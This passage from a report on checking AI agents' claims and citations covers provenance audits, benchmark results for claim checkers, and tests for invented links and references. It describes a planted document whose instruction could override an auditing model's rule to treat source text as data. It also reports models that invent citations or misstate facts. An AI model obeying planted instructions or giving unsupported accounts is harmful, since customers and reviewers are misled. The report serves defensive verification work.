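| Grounded | Supported | Any verdict | Inflation averaged 3% from 1915 to 1970, copied from someone's reading notes |
| Verified but ungrounded | Not supported | Supported | A correct definition of "cost of capital" that the agent never looked up |
| Unverified | Not supported | Insufficient | A range of 5% to 5.5% for property yields |
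| Hallucinated | Not supported | Contradicted | A share price up 16.6% for the year, when the retrieved data implied a fall of about 17% |

Zhou and colleagues ran 18 combinations of a model and agent software on 230 financial questions. The second check found that between 42.72% and 91.45% of each agent's ungrounded claims were correct. These would have been false alarms if every ungrounded claim had been treated as a hallucination. Most of the rest were unverified. Evidence contradicted only about 18% of the ungrounded claims even for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running on the Pi software, the agent with the lowest share of correct ones.

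A missing record can also make a claim look ungrounded. The two products with the highest shares of verified but ungrounded claims (62% and 71% of all claims) were also the only two with partial records of tool use. Unless the supplier saves every tool result in full, a provenance check will flag statements that the agent did look up.

A simple evidence check will miss the opposite error, a claim that is grounded but false. The inflation figure in the table is an example. The agent copied 3% correctly from the notes, but the book that the notes summarised gives about 2.5%. The audit found 231 such claims across the 18 agents. The published rates imply about 1,270 hallucinated claims, so roughly one in seven of the false claims found had support in the agent's own record.

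Agreement with a source is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. The supplier's refund policy determines what the supplier will refund, so a claim about refunds that agrees with the current policy is almost certainly true. A claim that a new boiler will halve the customer's gas use may be false even if a brochure supports it. Ungrounded claims deserve attention even when they are correct, because an agent that relies on its memory of the six-month limit will keep using it after the supplier changes the policy.

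### Stale, conflicting and planted sources

Suppose the supplier cut the limit from 12 months to six in September, but the old policy is still in the search index. A checker that finds the old page will mark the email as supported. Each policy therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the program has to choose the version that applied to the customer's payment, which may not be the newest. *AgenticFinBench* similarly allows only evidence from the same period to contradict a claim about financial data. This prevents false contradictions but can let errors through. Luo and colleagues found that when a memo presented an event after the reporting period as established fact, their program often had nothing to compare it with and returned "unverified".

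When sources conflict, the checker needs a ranking of their authority. Luo and colleagues told the agents writing the memos to prefer regulatory filings, then earnings releases, then presentations, then call transcripts. The supplier could rank its signed terms above its help pages. If the terms allow six months and a help page says 12, the email should then follow the terms. But customers may already have relied on the help page, as Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot, so the checker should also report the conflict to the staff who maintain the pages.

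A planted source is one that somebody has put where the agent will find it. A customer could attach a document titled "Refund policy, updated" giving a 24-month limit. If the checker searches attachments along with the supplier's own files, it may find support for whatever the customer wants. The document could also contain an instruction to mark every claim as supported. The auditing model in *AgenticFinBench* is told to treat any instructions in its sources as material to examine, but planted text may override that order.

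It is safer to decide in advance which sources can be used to check which claims. For claims about refund policy, the program could search only a document store that customers and agents can't write to. Otherwise, if the agent emailed the same customer "12 months" last week, the search may return that email from the account history as evidence.

Lists of trusted websites are harder to get right. Saeed and Razniewski scored 133 websites for quality and used only pages with a score of at least 60. They also blocked Wikipedia, social media and an AI answer engine from their web searches. Yet their scoring rules give any unknown site ending in .org a score of 70, and anyone can register a .org address. This may have done no harm in a study where nobody was trying to cheat, but if the check decided which claims reach customers, someone could easily get a false claim approved by publishing support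 for it on a new .org site.

### Four ways to consult the evidence

A checker can test some claims without reading text. Luo and colleagues label each claim by type and send it to a method suited to that type. The table applies three of their methods to sentences the supplier's agent might write, and adds a fourth from the EG-VAR system.

| Method | Suitable claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text lookup | Policies, reasons and descriptions | "Double charges are refundable for 12 months" |
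| Match against a store of official facts | Single values with a clear name and date | "Your standing charge is 52p a day" |
| Recalculation | Totals, differences and percentages | "Your bill is 8% lower than last winter's" |
| Machine-checked derivation | Conclusions from several recorded values that others may need to audit | "March was your most expensive month this year" |

Text lookup covers the widest range of claims, but a program or model must interpret the wording correctly. A fact store holds values that have already been extracted and labelled, so the comparison is exact once the program has found the right entry. Most of the risk is in choosing the wrong entry, because a store may contain the standing charge for several regions and dates. Recalculation can test a figure that no document contains, but the program needs the right inputs and formula. For example, "8% lower" could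 refer to the bill or the amount of energy used.

Luo and colleagues counted which method had found each contradicted claim. For three of the four agents, text lookup found 61% to 65% of them and the fact store 34% to 38%. For the fourth, Codex, the fact store found 75% and text lookup 22%. Recalculation from other figures in the same table found at most one claim per agent, although wrong growth rates made up 6% to 25% of the contradicted claims. The other methods must have caught nearly all of those, perhaps because filings often print the growth rate. These shares suggest that a checker with only one method would miss many errors, but they don't show which method is most accurate, since each received different claims.

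### Deriving a claim from recorded results

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes EG-VAR, which accepts a claim only with a formal proof that starts from recorded tool results. It works in four stages:

1. A language model translates the claim into a formal statement, such as "month *x* has the highest total in the billing table", with *x* left open.
2. The model calls tools to read or add up cells in the table. The surrounding software records each result, and the model has no way to create such a record itself.
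3. Rules prepared in advance for each table state what its cells mean, for example that the "month" column identifies the row.
4. The model fills in *x* and proposes a proof. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model can try again, and if it runs out of attempts, the system gives no answer.

Lean rejects any bad proof the model proposes. Anyone with the saved proof and the table's rules can repeat the check later without rerunning the model.

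Ren tested the system on 120 questions about single tables. When the formal statements were written in advance, the system, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every question correctly. With the same tools but no proofs, Sonnet answered 95% correctly. When Sonnet also had to translate the questions into formal statements, accuracy fell to 84.2%. With Claude Opus, it was 87.5%. Some of the shortfall came from unanswered questions, ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key. But Sonnet misunderstood 3.3% of the questions and Opus 1.7%, and Lean can't detect such errors, just as a solver can't detect a mistranslated refund policy.

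The proofs were most useful when a table conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Ren changed cells in real tables, for example by setting Italy's GDP to $50, and then asked for comparisons. With ordinary tools, Sonnet followed the table in 16 of 20 cases with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with subtle ones, and gave the real-world answer in the rest. EG-VAR followed the table every time. A claim checker built on a language model could make the same mistake as Sonnet. If most companies in its training data allow 12 months for refunds, it may accept "12 months" even when it has been given a policy that allows six.

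In the same test, EG-VAR treated conclusions from the false figures as verified, which shows the limit of the method. Ren excludes corrupted sources and incorrect table rules from the guarantee, and did not test text documents or claims that combine several tables. Somebody also has to prepare and review the rules for every new table. For the supplier's bills, a few lines of ordinary code can find the most expensive month, and a formal proof would add little. A proof makes more sense for figures that a regulator or auditor will want to check again, drawn from tables that the organisation uses often enough to justify preparing the rules.

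## How accurate claim checkers are

Lean can't accept an invalid proof, but most claims need a checker that interprets text, and those checkers are often wrong. The best one scored about 79.5% on the main public benchmark in November 2026, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Types of checker

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers usually train these models on pairs of sentences, so the models can struggle when the evidence spans several sentences. For example, if one sentence of the supplier's policy sets a six-month limit and another makes an exception for businesses, the model may need both sentences to judge the email.

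*MiniCheck* (Tang, 2024) released a small model built to check a claim against a whole document. It was trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims, and it matched GPT-4, then a leading model, while being much cheaper. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reported that checking its benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

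A developer can also use a general language model as a judge by giving it the document and the claim and asking whether the document supports the claim. This needs no extra training, and a strong model can combine evidence from several places, but it may also use information from its training data that isn't in the document.

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", including TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and Bespoke Labs' Nimble, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. Such a model might return 0.08 when asked whether the supplier's policy supports the 12-month claim. The supplier would choose how high the probability must be for the email to be sent.

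The last type is a panel of several models. One reason to use a panel is that a single judge may favour text from its own model family, so FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, combines the scores of several judges. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial panel of three models, called readers. Readers A and B are decision models. Unless both are confident that the document supports the claim, the system also consults Reader C, a general frontier model. The system asks about each part of a claim separately, starts from even odds, and limits how far any one answer can move them. It counts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it.

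### The November 2026 standings

LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, including answers to questions and summaries of news and meetings. Each claim comes with a document and a human label of "supported" or "not supported", so the benchmark can't measure whether a checker distinguishes contradicted claims from those with insufficient evidence.

The score for each dataset is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%, although about 78% of the claims are supported. The final score is the unweighted average of the 11 dataset scores, so the one dataset that supplies more than half of the claims counts the same as a dataset with 358 claims.

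The table shows the six highest published averages in mid-November 2026 and the result Hobbs and Hinson report for their own system. It also gives scores on two of the hardest datasets. AggreFact-CNN tests summaries of full-length news articles, and ExpertQA tests answers to questions written by experts.

| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.51 | 76.45 | 59.98 |
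| nimble-v4-max | 79.45 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

Differences of a point or less between these scores mean little. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average, 78.47 to 80.53, includes the scores of five of the other six systems. The interval is wide partly because some datasets are small. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so missing one more of them would have lowered GauntletScore's average by 0.08 points and put it in second place.

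The ranking also depends heavily on that dataset. Without it, nimble-v4-max would average 80.6 and GauntletScore 79.8. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, describe the two systems as statistically indistinguishable, which is fair. They took sensible precautions, including freezing the system before the test and running every test claim only once. GauntletScore's own search for evidence was switched off, so the test covered only how well it judges supplied text.

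### What the average hides

On average across the 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of the supported claims and flags 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Reader A on its own accepts 89.1% and flags 66.6%. Their balanced accuracies differ by only 1.7 points, but they would behave very differently in use. If the supplier checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, then at these rates GauntletScore would catch about 39 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 172 supported ones, while Reader A would catch about 33 and wrongly flag about 104.

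| Result | GauntletScore | Reader A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 39 | 33 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 11 | 17 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 172 | 104 |
| Precision | 18% | 24% |

GauntletScore catches about five more faults than Reader A (rounding makes the gap look slightly larger than it is) but raises 68 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if flagged emails take little work to handle.

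A message with more claims is also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If errors are independent, GauntletScore would wrongly flag at least one claim in 55% of emails that make four supported claims, and Reader A would do so in 37%. The rates for refund emails would probably be lower, because many of the benchmark's documents are harder to interpret than a short policy. GauntletScore accepts from 60.5% of supported claims on ExpertQA to 96.0% on REVEAL, a dataset for checking chains of reasoning.

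Part of the difference between the two systems comes from their thresholds. Hobbs and Hinson counted any probability of at least 0.5 from Reader A as support, and a higher threshold would have made it stricter. They also asked it only one question about each claim, and a different wording might have worked better. LLM-AggreFact tests every system without tuning its threshold to each dataset, but recommends exploring it in practice. The supplier could tune the threshold on a sample of its own emails, as it would for a classifier of prohibited content.

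It isn't clear that GauntletScore's panel is more accurate than its strongest member, Reader C. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel's balanced accuracy was 80.00% and Reader C's was 79.63%, a gap that could easily be chance. The panel kept more supported claims than Reader C (82.5% against 79.7%) but caught fewer unsupported ones (77.5% against 79.5%), as expected, since it requires two readers to agree on a contradiction.

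Agreement between confident readers predicted accuracy better than the average score did. Readers A and B were both highly confident that 5,911 claims, about a fifth of the total, were supported, and they were right 98.7% of the time.

A simple rule for comparing numbers did much worse. It rejected 136 claims, but 107 of them were supported. The exact comparisons in *VERITYGATE* had a similar problem with numbers written in different ways. Such rules suit structured fields, where the format is fixed, better than ordinary prose.

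### Long articles and expert answers

Many checkers miss a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary. On AggreFact-CNN, Reader A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33, which is the main reason for its high score on this dataset. The errors that GauntletScore caught and Reader A missed were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer the article never names. In about half of these cases, reading the summary one sentence at a time isolated the mistake. Because the dataset has so few unsupported claims, the 95% interval for GauntletScore's result is wide, from 69.8 to 83.0.

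Accuracy tends to fall as documents get longer. Reader A scored 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on documents of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the supplier would probably get better verdicts by giving the checker the relevant section of the refund policy, with its heading and exceptions, instead of the full terms and conditions.

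Splitting a claim into parts and checking each one can also make a checker too strict. On WiCE, which checks statements in Wikipedia against the sources they cite, GauntletScore kept 71% of supported claims while Reader A kept 88%. In a sample of its errors, GauntletScore often rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. AI agents reviewed that sample and no person checked their work, so this explanation is tentative.

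ExpertQA is difficult for every leading system. GauntletScore accepted 60.5% of the supported claims in ExpertQA and caught 59.5% of the unsupported ones, which is not far above guessing. A checker that averages 79% may be right much less often when a supplier's agent answers technical questions about boilers or solar panels.

#### Disputed labels

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Expert annotators labelled the datasets, but deciding whether a document supports a claim often takes judgement. For example, one annotator may accept "refundable for six months" as a fair summary of "within six months of making the payment", while another may object that it leaves out the starting date.

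*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21% of the labels in the benchmark's development set, which is meant for building and tuning checkers. The share of labels that are wrong is unknown, because GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes and nobody reviewed the disagreements. If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect checker would score 90%.

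Label errors could help explain why the best scores have risen so little. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck led the benchmark in 2024 with a score of 77.4, about two points below the current leaders. Label errors could also explain why systems from different companies all score close to 60 on ExpertQA, though difficult claims could produce the same pattern. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them during training, which would make its score too high.

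### Evidence or memory

A checker can give the right verdict without using the evidence, because it may remember the fact from training. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* tested for this by changing values in tables. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, instead removed the evidence:

1. The model judges a claim and lists the sentences it relied on.
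2. A program deletes those sentences from the document.
3. The model judges the same claim again. If it depends on the evidence, it should now answer that there is not enough information.
4. The program repeats the deletion and the question until it has removed evidence four times.

The table gives results on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. The last two columns show how much of the model's original accuracy remained after evidence was removed, so lower is better. Before the removal, the evidence supported or contradicted every claim in the test.

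| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Left after one removal | Left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with missing evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama more accurate, but its answers hardly depended on whether the evidence was there. Its training examples always contained the evidence, so it never learned to answer that there wasn't enough. For the version in the last row, Deng and colleagues also trained the model on copies of the documents without the supporting sentences, where the correct answer was "not enough information". The two versions were almost equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

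The results after one removal may exaggerate the use of memory, since another sentence in the document may support the same claim. The results after four removals are better evidence, and they vary by subject. On scientific and COVID-19 claims, the four untrained models kept at most about 7% of their original accuracy. Memory seems to matter most for well-known facts, such as where a famous band formed. Most of the results don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence. The models tested are also old by current standards.

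Training with missing evidence can lower accuracy. On claims about climate, the resulting model was 74.9% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

The supplier can run a similar test on its own checker. It would delete the time limit from a copy of the refund policy, then run the checker on the claim that double charges are refundable for 12 months. If the verdict is still "supported", the checker is probably relying on memorized policies from other companies or inferring more than the remaining text supports.

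### What compact checkers can do

A company can run small checkers cheaply on its own computers, without sending customers' messages to another provider. ThinknCheck has only 1 billion parameters and writes a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the much larger MiniCheck's 77.4. Rao and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's development examples, which probably helped, so the score may not carry over to other kinds of text.

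ThinknCheck scored lower on scientific claims. On SciFact, a set of claims paired with research abstracts, it scored 64.7, while MiniCheck scored 50.0, no better than guessing. Both did little better than guessing on claims that required arithmetic, with accuracies of 52.2% and 51.3%. The supplier should therefore use code to check a claim such as "You paid £168 and owed £84, so we are refunding £84".

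A version of ThinknCheck that gave only a verdict scored 57.5 on LLM-AggreFact, so the written explanation seems to matter for a model this small. The same version scored 21.7 on SciFact, far below chance, which suggests unreadable or reversed answers rather than just weak judgement. A similar fault may have lowered its LLM-AggreFact score. MiniCheck does well without writing an explanation, so larger models may not need one. ThinknCheck's explanations worked best at medium length. When they were short, the model tended to accept claims that merely repeated words from the document.

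An agent can't tell from a verdict alone what to fix. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error, explain it and propose a correction. For the supplier's email, such a model could identify "12 months" as a wrong circumstance and replace it with "six months".

On Bai and colleagues' own test, the better of the two trained models correctly classified an average of 92.3% of cases across six types of error and error-free text. The best general model, GPT-4o, scored 64.7%. GPT-5 scored lower, partly because it classified only 41% of the error-free texts as sound. However, the same procedure produced the errors in the training data and the test. When a different language model created the errors, the better trained model's score fell to 81.5%.

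It also did well on six public datasets with yes-or-no verdicts, where its average F1 across the two verdicts was 83.7%, compared with 81.4% for MiniCheck and 85.9% for GPT-5. These figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, even where the datasets have the same names. MiniCheck scored 72.9% on ExpertQA in this test, while the leaderboard's top systems score about 60, so the set-ups must differ.

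With the detailed output, each check took more than half a minute, and a program couldn't parse 5 to 7% of the models' answers. The supplier would need to treat unreadable answers as failed checks, or those emails would go out unchecked.

### Scientific claims and the cost of requiring agreement

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared an entailment model with three general models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, giving every model the same five retrieved sentences for each claim. It also tested a cautious combination that returned "supported" or "contradicted" only if the entailment model and a general model agreed, and "not enough evidence" otherwise.

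The table gives the average F1 for the three verdicts, with each verdict counted equally.

| General model | Alone | Combined with the entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The entailment model alone scored only 0.32, but much of the shortfall came from how the researchers combined its results. The model judged each sentence separately, and a formula then compared the probabilities of support and contradiction but ignored the probability of neither. Even if the five sentences were almost certainly irrelevant, the tiny remaining probabilities could still decide the verdict. The method labelled 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence as either supported or contradicted. The researchers had chosen the formula using a sample that contained no such claims. On SciFact, where every claim in the test was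 either supported or contradicted, the entailment model was 74% accurate, about the same as the general models.

Requiring agreement made the results worse because the entailment model was usually wrong when the two disagreed. With Qwen3, the combination corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The precision of "supported" verdicts stayed at 94%, while the share of supported claims recognised fell from 63% to 49%.

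Checkers with similar overall accuracy can also differ widely in how often they recognise contradicted claims, the verdict that matters most. Llama was slightly more accurate than Qwen3 across all the claims, at 81.1% against 80.8%, but it recognised only 39% of the contradicted claims, compared with 80% for Qwen3. That difference matters far more than overall accuracy when checking an email that misstates a refund limit.

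### How often current models add unsupported content

Even when given the source text, current models often add details it doesn't support. The company Vectara tracks this by asking models to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided. Its own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

Hobbs and Hinson report that in the leaderboard's table of 22 October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. Newer models weren't consistently better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

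These rates are the share of summaries that contain an error, not the share of individual claims that are wrong. A long summary has more chances to contain an error, so a model that writes more may have a higher rate even if each sentence is equally reliable. The rate also leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could improve its result by declining the difficult ones. Vectara publishes the share of articles answered and the average summary length to help readers allow for both effects.

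HHEM's own errors affect the figures too. If it flags a share *d* of faulty summaries and a share *f* of sound ones, and the true hallucination rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

As an invented example, if HHEM catches 60% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, a measured rate of 12.1% means a true rate of about 16%. HHEM's actual error rates may differ between models because the models have different writing styles, so small gaps on the leaderboard could come from the checker. Vectara's researchers have also built a different judge, which gives a general language model examples of hallucinations labelled by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites limitations in existing detection methods as the reason for this work.

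The supplier's agent has an easier task than writing most of these summaries, because a refund policy may fit on a page. Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of long and complex articles, some of which run to 32,000 tokens.

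## Checking that citations exist and say what is claimed

An agent can also cite evidence for its own claims. For example, the supplier's email might say "Double charges are refundable for 12 months (Household Refund Terms 2026, section 4)". Readers tend to treat a citation as proof, so a bad one can make a false claim more convincing. Checking a citation takes three tests.

| Test | Question | How the citation could fail |
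|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | The supplier never published any Household Refund Terms |
| Details | Are the title, author, date and section right? | The terms exist, but refunds are in section 6 |
| Support | Does the source back the sentence? | Section 4 covers refunds but sets a limit of six months |

In the last row, the citation passes the first two tests and fails the third. The Air Canada chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it linked to a page that contradicted its answer. The tests go in this order because the first often takes only a web request or a database lookup, while the third requires a person or a model to read the source.

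### Telling a dead link from an invented one

A link may fail because the page has gone or because the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two like this:

1. A program requests each address. If it gets an error or no connection, the link is broken. The program makes an exception for error 403, which many websites return to automated visitors while letting people in.
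2. It looks up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If there is no copy, the link counts as invented.

Whether a link is stale or invented affects the repair. A stale link may only need a new address, but an invented one suggests that the agent never read a source.

Rao and colleagues applied the method to about 23,000 links from ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were broken and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. The table shows four of the systems, two of which are deep research agents that run many searches to write a long report. The other two answer a question with the help of a search.

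| System | Links | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

None of GPT-4o's broken links were stale, so all of them were apparently invented. It may have written some addresses from memory instead of copying them from its search results. Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the simpler systems' average, so the gap may have more to do with Gemini than with deep research. The subject also made a difference in a separate test, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's healthcare links were broken, compared with 4.0%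 of its mathematics links.

The paper calls its rates of invented links a lower bound, which is doubtful. The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, so a real page that disappeared without being archived counts as invented, which pushes the rate up. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned the method into a tool called urlhealth and let three models call it while answering 435 expert questions. The models could replace any link that failed.

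| Model | Broken before | Broken after | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is less complete than it looks because the tool can't classify the links in the last column, whose sites time out, require payment or block programs. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for every model, the unknown links would add about two percentage points of dead links for GPT-5.1 and Claude, bringing each total closer to 3% than 1%.

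The tool also works only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still broken, and 48 invented links survived as many as 14 rounds of correction. The supplier's program should therefore run the check itself on the finished email and block any link that fails.

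Allowing only links to pages that the agent opened during the conversation would be safer still. Rao and colleagues suggest this restriction but didn't test it. Similarly, *VERITYGATE*'s first gate rejects any claim whose evidence ID doesn't exist. For a refund email, the agent could choose from a list of the supplier's help pages, and the program could insert the chosen page's URL.

### Checking titles, authors and dates

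A bibliography entry has more parts that can be wrong, and often has no link to test. After the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers. Conferences now use automated checkers, and *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well such checkers work.

Their benchmark has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are real. The rest contain errors of 14 types, such as a made-up DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), the wrong conference, another paper's authors, or a title with one or two words changed. Most of the false entries are artificial. The table shows results on the benchmark's development set. The last column shows precision, calculated with the formula, for a bibliography in which 2% of entries are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

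| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Fixed rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

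DeepSeek and Sonnet catch about the same share of false entries, but without lookups DeepSeek wrongly flags more than four times as many real ones.

None of these rates is stable. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate was 7.2% in May and 15.4% in September. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many models also treat unfamiliar papers as invented, so GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. A model used for this job needs regular retesting, with recent publications in the test set.

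#### Why database lookups caused false alarms

Two models flagged more real entries as false when they could look them up, although a database lookup should be more reliable than a model's memory. With access to three publication databases, GPT-5.1 also caught more false entries, but its precision didn't improve. Sonnet used a different lookup tool, and its false positive rate was more than triple the 12.7% it had scored without lookups in May.

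Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the models' tendency to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, although each database covers only some publications. If three databases each independently lack 15% of real papers, about 39% of real papers will be missing from at least one database, but only 0.3% from all three. It is better to flag an entry only if every database lacks it, or if a record is found and its details conflict with the citation. An entry missing from just one database should count as uncertain.

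#### Fixed rules first, then a model

The method in the last row of the table follows a similar principle. A program called bibtex-updater compares each entry with database records using fixed rules and marks it as verified, false or uncertain. Only the uncertain entries go to a model, which can do at most five lookups. Any entry the model can't settle counts as false.

Kim and colleagues call the result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's tests partly mirror the program's steps, so the program may do worse on errors its developers didn't anticipate. On a second set of entries, the false positive rate was 5.8%, which would lower precision from 35% to about 26% if the detection rate stayed the same.

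The ranking also depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong conference counts as a hallucination. If flagging such an entry counts as a false positive, bibtex-updater alone does better than the combination. A checker can avoid this dispute by reporting which test failed. A wrong year needs correcting, while a source that doesn't exist leaves the claim without its evidence.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

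The third test is an ordinary claim check, except that only the cited source counts as evidence, so a true sentence fails if it cites the wrong page.

Citation failures are common, though the rates depend on the scoring. Rao and colleagues cite two benchmarks of deep research agents. In DRBench (2025), between 6% and 22% of each system's citations were inaccurate. In DRACO (2026), the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. DRBench's scoring is based on the assumption that the cited pages can be opened, which makes the citations look more reliable than they are. If 10% of an agent's links are broken and 85% of the working links support their sentences, only about 77% of all its citations work and support their sentences.

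#### Where research agents go wrong

Many deep research systems divide the work between several agents. Searchers find and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They distinguish four errors:

- **Hallucination.** The material doesn't support the sentence.
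- **Uncited input reliance.** The material supports the sentence, but only through text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output.** The material had citations, but the agent left them all out.
- **Insufficient citations.** The agent kept only some of the citations that the sentence needs. For example, a note gives one source for a six-month limit and another for a 12-month limit, and the report mentions both limits but cites only the first source.

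The researchers tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table shows the share of sampled sentences from Nvidia's AI-Q system that contained an error.

| Part of AI-Q | Sentences or extracts with an error |
|---|---|
| Searcher, copying extracts from one page | 3.8% |
| Searcher, summarising several pages | 62.0% |
| Researcher | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% |

Errors were rare when an agent worked from a single page. In MS-Agent, another of the systems, 0.9% of sentences in single-page summaries had errors, compared with 61.6% of sentences by the agent that wrote the report's chapters.

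AI-Q's orchestrator made fewer errors than its researcher, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were attributed to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. Another is that the definitions attribute an error to the orchestrator when it repeats an uncited note, even though the researcher left out the citation. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

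These rates are rough because a language model judged the sentences, and its label matched the human one in 76% of a sample of 50. Acting on the diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their cited sources rose by about five percentage points, and the reports were no worse. If one of the supplier's agents looks up the refund policy and another writes the email, the first should pass on the policy's exact text and section number, not a summary.

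### Court filings

Invented citations can end up in court filings when nobody runs these tests. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. According to the company Vaquill, its page listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. An earlier version had 1,352.

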